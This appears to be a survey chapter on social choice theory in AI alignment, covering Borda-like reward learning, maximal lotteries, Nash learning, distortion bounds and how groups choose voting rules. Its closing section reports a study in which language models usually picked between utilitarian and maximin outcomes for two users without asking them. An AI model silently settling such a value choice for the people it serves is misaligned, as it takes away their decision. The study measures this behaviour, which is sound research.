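- Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top, trying responses in order of their Copeland scores. They accept a response only if some linear reward can put it in that place without overruling a unanimous preference. This rule meets both demands.
- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting method but change the data. In an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount, the fit respects unanimous preferences. It can still overrule majorities.
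- Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to each response's linear reward and keep the corrections as small as possible. New responses have no correction, so only the linear part is usable in practice. On real data with labels from individual annotators, that part violated the demands 16.12 percent less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

### Maximal lotteries and self-play

A language model doesn't have to give everyone the same response every time, since it draws its responses from a probability distribution. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, therefore propose training it to follow the maximal lotteries from the discussion of distortion. Write m(x, y) for the number of agents who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

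sum over x and y of p(x) × q(y) × m(x, y) ≥ 0.

If we draw one option from p and one from q, the option from p does at least as well on average in a majority vote.

In the 19-agent cycle, X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 9 and Z beats X by 7. For a three-option cycle, such a lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so here X gets 9/17, Y gets 7/17 and Z gets 1/17. Against Y, the lottery gains an average of 9/17 × 1 votes from drawing X and loses an average of 1/17 × 9 from drawing Z, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against X and Z.

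X gets the largest share because it beats Y, the only option that beats Z. This is a strange result, since X has the lowest Borda score of the three and Y wins under minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny.

In the 55-agent profile, maximal lotteries give E probability 1 because E is the Condorcet winner, even though it beats D by only one vote. In support of this rule, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about how agents compare lotteries, it is the only one that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to chance.

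Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with a self-play method called Nash learning. They first fit a model that predicts what share of people would prefer one response to another. This model can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each response a single score. The language model then competes against a copy of itself, and training makes the winning responses more likely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the best strategy in this game is a maximal lottery if people choose at random when they are indifferent.

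They tested the idea by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 artificial comparisons from invented populations and asking it to name a favourite colour. In one population, two-fifths of people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and three-fifths ranked blue first, then red, then green. RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red, the Borda count winner, while self-play produced one that almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When only red and blue were available, both methods gave blue. When a population's preferences formed a balanced cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on a single arbitrary colour.

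These tests confirm the theory in a setting with three one-word answers, which is much simpler than open-ended writing. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which introduced the method, trained several larger-scale policies and compared them with an RLHF baseline. The judge was another language model, PaLM 2 Large, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of what people prefer. Self-play can be unstable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a stabilising step and proves that the resulting method converges with high probability.

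### How much average utility training can lose

People don't always pick the response they like better, especially when two seem about equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this inconsistency as a source of information about how strongly people feel. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that the person picks x over y with probability

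1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they like better. With β = 5, a person picks the better response 62 percent of the time if the utilities differ by 0.1, and 99 percent of the time if they differ by 1.

Distortion is again a worst-case ratio, here between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the training method delivers. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

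(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

To see why, suppose 2.5 percent of people value response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With β = 5, the minority nearly always picks *a*, while each member of the majority picks the other response only about 51 percent of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50 to 50. The data therefore don't distinguish *a* from the other responses, although its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other. If there are many responses, a method that relies on these data can find *a* only by luck.

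The table shows the guarantees for large β:

| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about β and the order of β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

RLHF does so badly in the last column because its rewards can depend mostly on comparisons with a response the trained model hardly ever gives. Suppose annotators mostly compare a and b with a third response, c, that the original model almost never produces. The penalty for changing the model keeps c rare, so training effectively has to choose between a and b. If a tiny minority loves b and almost everyone else mildly prefers a to b, b may beat c slightly more often than a does. RLHF then gives b the higher reward, although a is far better on average.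 Nash learning avoids this because both copies in its game must stay close to the original model.

RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developers choose the pairs in certain uneven ways. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Uneven pair selection is also a problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. All these results are worst cases, not measurements of trained models.

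Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same model. Suppose two equally large groups have different favourites, each worth 1 to the group that prefers it and 0 to the other. Any fixed lottery between the two yields an average utility of 0.5, but a system that knows which group a user belongs to can give everyone 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to use group membership. Its method matches the best possible guarantee for every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap.

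The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Serving groups differently works well for coffee, but less well when one user's response affects other people, as with instructions for making a weapon.

### Should social choice theory guide alignment?

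In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a position paper that social choice theory should guide AI alignment when people give conflicting feedback. The results on reward learning support their argument. Developers had been using a version of the Borda count without choosing it, and social choice theory made it possible to identify the rule, predict its failures and find alternatives. The results don't establish that maximal lotteries are the right replacement, because the choice between Borda and Condorcet is as contested here as in elections.

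A different objection is that people's values are more than preferences to be added up. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by critics who argue that alignment must allow for deliberation, moral disagreement, and values that change with time and context. In the admissions example, a well-off student who chooses the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant might, after hearing how the grant helps others, agree that the chatbot should mention it. The comparisons record only the student's choice, and no aggregation rule can recover a judgment the student hasn't yet formed.

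This is a good reason to let people discuss the issues before asking for their preferences. But discussion seldom removes all disagreement, so a group that has deliberated still needs an aggregation rule. Bachmann and colleagues similarly expect deliberation to help people form their preferences, and they don't want to reduce democracy to aggregation.

Their own proposal is to model a deployed AI system as an aggregation rule. The input is the preferences of everyone the system affects, and the output is how the system behaves. No vote has to take place for the system to count as an aggregation rule. We can then ask the same questions about it that we ask about other aggregation rules. For example, a system that does whatever its developer wants is a dictatorship, and one that produces a response less often after more people come to favour it violates monotonicity.

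A rule must give an answer for every profile of preferences, but developers can observe a deployed system's behaviour for only one. To see how it would have responded to different preferences, they would have to retrain it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues did this on a small scale by training the same model on different populations, but doing so for a leading chatbot would be extremely expensive. For large systems, the evidence will probably have to come from proofs about the training method and experiments on smaller models.

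Bachmann and colleagues also look for collective decisions in AI development. People may disagree about whether to build a system, which data to use, how to merge conflicting labels and what the system should optimise. The researchers match these decisions to known problems in social choice, such as selecting several options at once, dividing a budget into shares and estimating a fact. They offer this as a conceptual framework and don't test any particular procedure.

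### Language models as stand-ins for voters

Asking people about all these decisions would take a lot of their time, and many wouldn't answer. A language model could vote on their behalf. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) sketches a travel recommender in which separate agents represent tourists, businesses and third parties such as local communities. Each agent ranks the destinations, and a rule such as Borda or ranked pairs combines the rankings. The researchers have not yet tested the design.

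Early evidence on whether models vote like people was mixed. In 2024 Joshua Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Llama 2 with human participants in a voting experiment. The voting method and the order of the options influenced the models' choices, and the researchers warned that using such models could make collective outcomes less diverse.

*Generative AI voting* (2026) is a much larger test, with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 real elections. The simulated choices were more consistent in simple majority elections than in those with complex ballots that ask for detailed preferences. Proportional aggregation rules, especially one called equal shares, gave fairer results both when people voted themselves and when models voted for them. The benefit was greatest for people likely to abstain.

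Equal shares divides a budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose ten residents have a budget of 100. Six want a playground and a car park, which cost 50 each, and four want a library, which costs 40. If the four don't vote, the six control the whole budget and spend it on the playground and the car park. If accurate stand-ins vote for the four, each resident controls 10, so the six can afford only one of their projects and the four can pay for the library. A rule that funds projects in order of votes would leave the library out even with perfectly accurate stand-ins.

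Accuracy still matters under equal shares, because one stand-in that wrongly rejected the library would leave it 10 short. Since language models share many errors, stand-ins built on the same model might misjudge all four residents in the same way.

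## How should a group choose its rule?

In the 55-agent profile, five well-known rules pick five different winners, so whoever chooses the rule can also choose the outcome. Letting the agents vote on the rule leads to a regress, because that vote needs its own rule, choosing that rule needs another vote, and so on.

Voting on the rule may also settle nothing. Suppose the 55 agents know one another's ballots and must choose among plurality, a two-option runoff, instant-runoff, Borda and minimax. An agent who cares only about the outcome ranks the rules by the options they would pick. Someone who ranks the options A D E C B therefore puts plurality first, Borda second and minimax third. The ballots on rules are the ballots on options with each option replaced by the rule that picks it, so each of the five rules selects itself.

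### Rules that choose themselves

The regress would stop at a rule that the group would keep even if it used that same rule to reconsider it. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, made this idea precise. A neutral rule is universally self-selective if it picks itself from every finite set of neutral rules that includes it, whatever the agents' preferences over the options. (Agents are indifferent between rules that pick the same option. It is enough that the rule picks itself under some way of breaking those ties.)

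Borda passes this test against the four rivals above but fails it when minimax is the only rival. Of the 55 agents, 28 prefer minimax because it picks E instead of D. With only two candidates, Borda is a majority vote, so a group that uses Borda would replace it with minimax.

Koray proved that dictatorships are the only universally self-selective rules among neutral rules that always adopt an option every agent ranks first. Suppose a rule picks x. For any other option y, some rival rule picks y in the same profile, and a vote between the two rules is equivalent to a vote between x and y with every other option removed. To select itself, the rule must pick x in that vote too, so its choice can't depend on the losing options. Koray then derives Arrow's conditions, which imply a dictator. In Condorcet's cycle, for example, any rule that decides between two options by majority would lose to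 some rival, because whichever option it picks, two of the three agents prefer the same other option.

Real referendums usually set the current rule against a single rival. In 2011, for example, 67.9 percent of British voters chose to keep plurality rather than adopt instant-runoff. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, proved that testing a rule against one rival at a time excludes exactly the same rules as Koray's test. They also found an exception. If every profile that can arise has a Condorcet winner, picking that winner is the only self-selective rule that is anonymous and neutral and respects unanimity. In the 55-agent profile, minimax would survive a vote against any rival because E beats every other option.

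Lotteries offer another exception. Under random dictatorship, each agent can nominate its own dictatorship as the new rule. Drawing one of these nominations at random leaves each option's chance of winning unchanged, so the group in effect keeps its rule. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) showed that random dictatorship with equal chances is the only anonymous, neutral, monotonic and Pareto efficient rule that keeps itself in this way. A group that wants those properties but dislikes random dictatorship has to use a different rule to decide on rule changes.

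### Choosing a rule before the options are known

Koray's agents know what each rule would pick, but people often write a constitution before they know what they will vote on. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) studied groups that must decide how large a majority should be needed to change the status quo. They call a majority requirement self-stable if no other requirement can defeat it when the group votes under the current one, and they found that some groups have no self-stable requirement.

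A majority can vote to take power for itself even when its members don't know what they will want in future votes. Suppose five agents decide yes/no questions by majority, and each is equally likely to want either answer, independently of the others. Each agent then gets its way 68.75 percent of the time. If only three of them voted, those three would get their way 75 percent of the time, and they have enough votes to exclude the other two. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, proved that under these assumptions, dictatorship is the only monotonic rule respecting unanimity that agents could never vote to replace, if indifferent agents may vote either way. Gafni also considered agents who look ahead, in which case the three might keep the original rule because two of them could later exclude the third.

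Many constitutions try to prevent this by requiring a larger majority for amendments than for ordinary decisions. Gafni doubts that this always works, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can keep the amendment rule from having any effect. A separate amendment rule also doesn't end the regress, since the group still has to choose that rule somehow.

### Arguing from axioms

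A group can also start from axioms, the properties it wants a rule to have, and work out what they imply for its ballots. In the nine-agent example from the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, four axioms are enough to make option a the winner: anonymity, neutrality, consistency, and the requirement that an option ranked first by more than half of the agents should win.

The group now has a winner and a reason to choose it, without having chosen a rule. Plurality satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms are consistent. But b is the Condorcet winner, so anyone who thinks a Condorcet winner should always win has an even shorter argument for b.

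In 2023, Marie Christin Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss proposed a way to handle such conflicts. The group ranks its axioms and adopts the outcome given by the first axiom that leaves only one possible outcome for the actual ballots. With nine agents, b wins if the Condorcet axiom comes first, and a wins if the other four axioms, combined into one, come first. The group therefore has to agree on the ranking, which can be as hard as agreeing on the winner.

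Arguments from axioms are still useful because they show what a disagreement is about, which here is whether consistency matters more than a majority's preference between two options. Axioms can't settle that question by themselves, and Berker and colleagues note that even social choice theorists don't agree on the best rule. Sometimes no rule satisfies all the axioms a group wants, or so many do that the final choice is arbitrary.

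### Choosing by data

Berker and colleagues propose using a group's ballots to choose its rule, by looking for the one whose result would change least if the group collected its ballots again. They were partly inspired by peer-review experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two panels judge the same papers, and the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. Many people took this as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

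Their algorithm, Aggregation by Consistency, starts with a list F of acceptable ranking rules. It splits the agents at random into two groups, with ballots P₁ and P₂, applies each rule to both groups, and measures how far the two rankings disagree. It then picks the rule f in F that minimises

E[KT(f(P₁), f(P₂))],

the average disagreement over all random splits. KT, the Kendall tau distance, adds 1 for each pair of options that the two rankings put in opposite order and ½ for each pair that is tied in at least one of them. Without the penalty for ties, a rule that always ties every option would get a perfect score.

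Suppose a third of the agents rank a b c, a third a c b and a third b c a, with at least two agents in each third. The candidate rules are plurality and the veto rule, which counts only last places. Nobody ranks c first, so under plurality both halves of the agents nearly always put c last and can disagree only about a and b. The average disagreement is at most 1.31. All three options have the same number of last places overall, so if a has more than b in one half, it has fewer in the other. Under the veto rule, every pair is therefore either reversed between the halves or tied in both, and the average disagreement is at least 1.5. The algorithm picks plurality because its average disagreement is lower.

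The algorithm has some attractive properties. If it picks plurality for a set of rankings, it picks the veto rule when every ranking is reversed. If only the first places carry information and the lower places are evenly shuffled, it picks plurality. Any method that picks the rule with the highest total utility fails this shuffling test, because all scoring rules return the same ranking on such ballots and so get the same utility. But the algorithm can violate monotonicity even if every rule on the list satisfies it, because extra support for an option can lead the algorithm to pick a rule that ranks the option lower. Berker and colleagues proved that no anonymous method can avoid this and also pass the reversal test.

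Finding the best scoring rule exactly is impractical. Even deciding whether any scoring rule gives identical rankings for one particular split is NP-complete, so the researchers usually tested ten random splits and searched for good weights by trial and error. They tried the method on several kinds of data:

- In simulations with a known true ranking, the maximum-likelihood rule for each model was both the most consistent and the closest to the truth.
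- For 119 proposals for telescope time, ranking by average score gave a disagreement of 36.4 percent of the maximum. Ranking by each proposal's highest score gave 40.9 percent, and by its lowest score 44.4 percent.
- In 21 of 25 American city elections held under instant-runoff, at least one rule gave no disagreement at all, but it wasn't always the same rule. Instant-runoff was sometimes the least consistent.
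- In Formula One motor racing, the changes to the points system in 2003 and 2010 both made season rankings more consistent.

The main weakness of this approach is that a consistent rule can still be a bad one. A rule that always ranks the coast first is perfectly consistent, which is why the researchers consider only neutral and anonymous rules, but that restriction doesn't solve the problem. If we copy the 55-agent profile a thousand times, random halves of the 55,000 agents will be so similar that each of the five rules almost always picks the same winner in both. Plurality will reliably pick A, which 37,000 agents rank last, and minimax will pick E just as reliably, so consistency gives the group almost no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

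Choosing the rule after collecting the ballots also gives agents a new reason to misreport, since a false ballot can change the rule as well as the scores. Berker and colleagues treat the ballots as fixed and leave strategic behaviour to future work. Because the ballots determine the rule and the rule determines the ranking, the procedure is a ranking rule too, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

### Letting agents vote on axioms

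Agents may care about how a group decides as well as what it decides. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) therefore describes a decision as a profile x, a rule f and an outcome y = f(x). An axiom is a condition that each decision either obeys or violates. For example, "use a Pareto efficient rule" concerns only f, while "don't choose an option if there is another that everyone prefers" concerns x and y. Each agent states an axiom and accepts any decision that obeys it, and the group tries to make decisions that as many agents as possible accept.

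Choosing a rule is straightforward if every agent's axiom concerns only the rule, because the group can adopt the rule that the most agents accept. It is also straightforward if every axiom concerns only the profile and the outcome. A mix of the two kinds can make the choice impossible. Suppose Ana, Ben and the planner vote every day on whether to take the coast road or the motorway. Ana accepts any decision that follows that day's majority. Ben accepts only the rule "always take the coast", and the planner accepts only "always take the motorway".

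The group would do better to keep Ben's rule than to switch between it and the planner's rule. Ben's rule satisfies Ben every day, and it also satisfies Ana on days when the majority wants the coast. On the other days, the planner's rule satisfies Ana and the planner, but a group that switched to it on those days would be using majority rule, which neither Ben nor the planner accepts.

On a coast day, telling Ben that the group used his rule would therefore mislead him, because the group would have taken the motorway if the votes had been different. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. It can also occur with Schmidtlein and Endriss's ordered lists, which may combine the axioms into a rule that violates all of them.

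The framework makes these conflicts visible, but the group still needs a way to choose the method that chooses its rule. Counting how many agents accept each decision is a form of approval voting, and someone has to choose that method too. Abramowitz and Mattei also don't settle how to find out which axioms people hold. Agents could state axioms that favour the outcome they want. Studies cited by Berker and colleagues found that voters often prefer the rule that helps their own candidate.

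### When a language model picks the rule

In everyday use, a language model may choose the rule without anyone noticing. Suppose two people rate five options and ask a model which they should pick:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C ranks highest under the utilitarian sum, and D ranks highest under maximin. If a model simply recommends C, its recommendation assumes that the second person's large gain outweighs the first person's loss.

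*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, preprint, August 2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on this case and many like it. Half of the 2,000 pairs of ratings were randomly generated, and half came from real people's film ratings. Each model saw every case under three conditions, giving 18,000 responses. The prompt either didn't mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, told the model to leave that choice to the users, or delegated it to the model. The sum and maximin picked different options in 1,200 cases, and the table covers only those.

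| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended a single option** | | | |
| Authority unspecified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Users keep the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Model gets the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Picked the sum's winner when the model got the choice** | | | |
| Random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

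The near-zero rates when users kept the choice partly reflect the prompt, which instructed the models to consult the users if reasonable approaches led to different options. The models still helped, almost always explaining which option each approach would favour and asking which approach to use. When both people had the same favourite, GPT still recommended it every time, Claude 98.5 percent of the time and Qwen 82.8 percent.

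More worryingly, all three models usually picked an option without asking when the prompt didn't mention authority. Users who delegate the choice also can't predict which rule they will get. In the example above, GPT and Qwen picked C, while Claude picked D. No model has a fixed rule either. When Du repeated an identical prompt for 250 cases, GPT changed its choice 8.0 percent of the time, Qwen 10.0 percent and Claude 20.4 percent.

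The study covers only two users, five options and a single exchange, with preferences stated as numbers. Larger groups, or people who describe their wishes in words and negotiate over several turns, might get different treatment. The study also has only one author, and nobody has replicated it yet.

When Du told the models which rule to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, so the differences between them don't come from an inability to apply the rules. Two people who want a particular rule can therefore name it in the prompt if they can agree on one.
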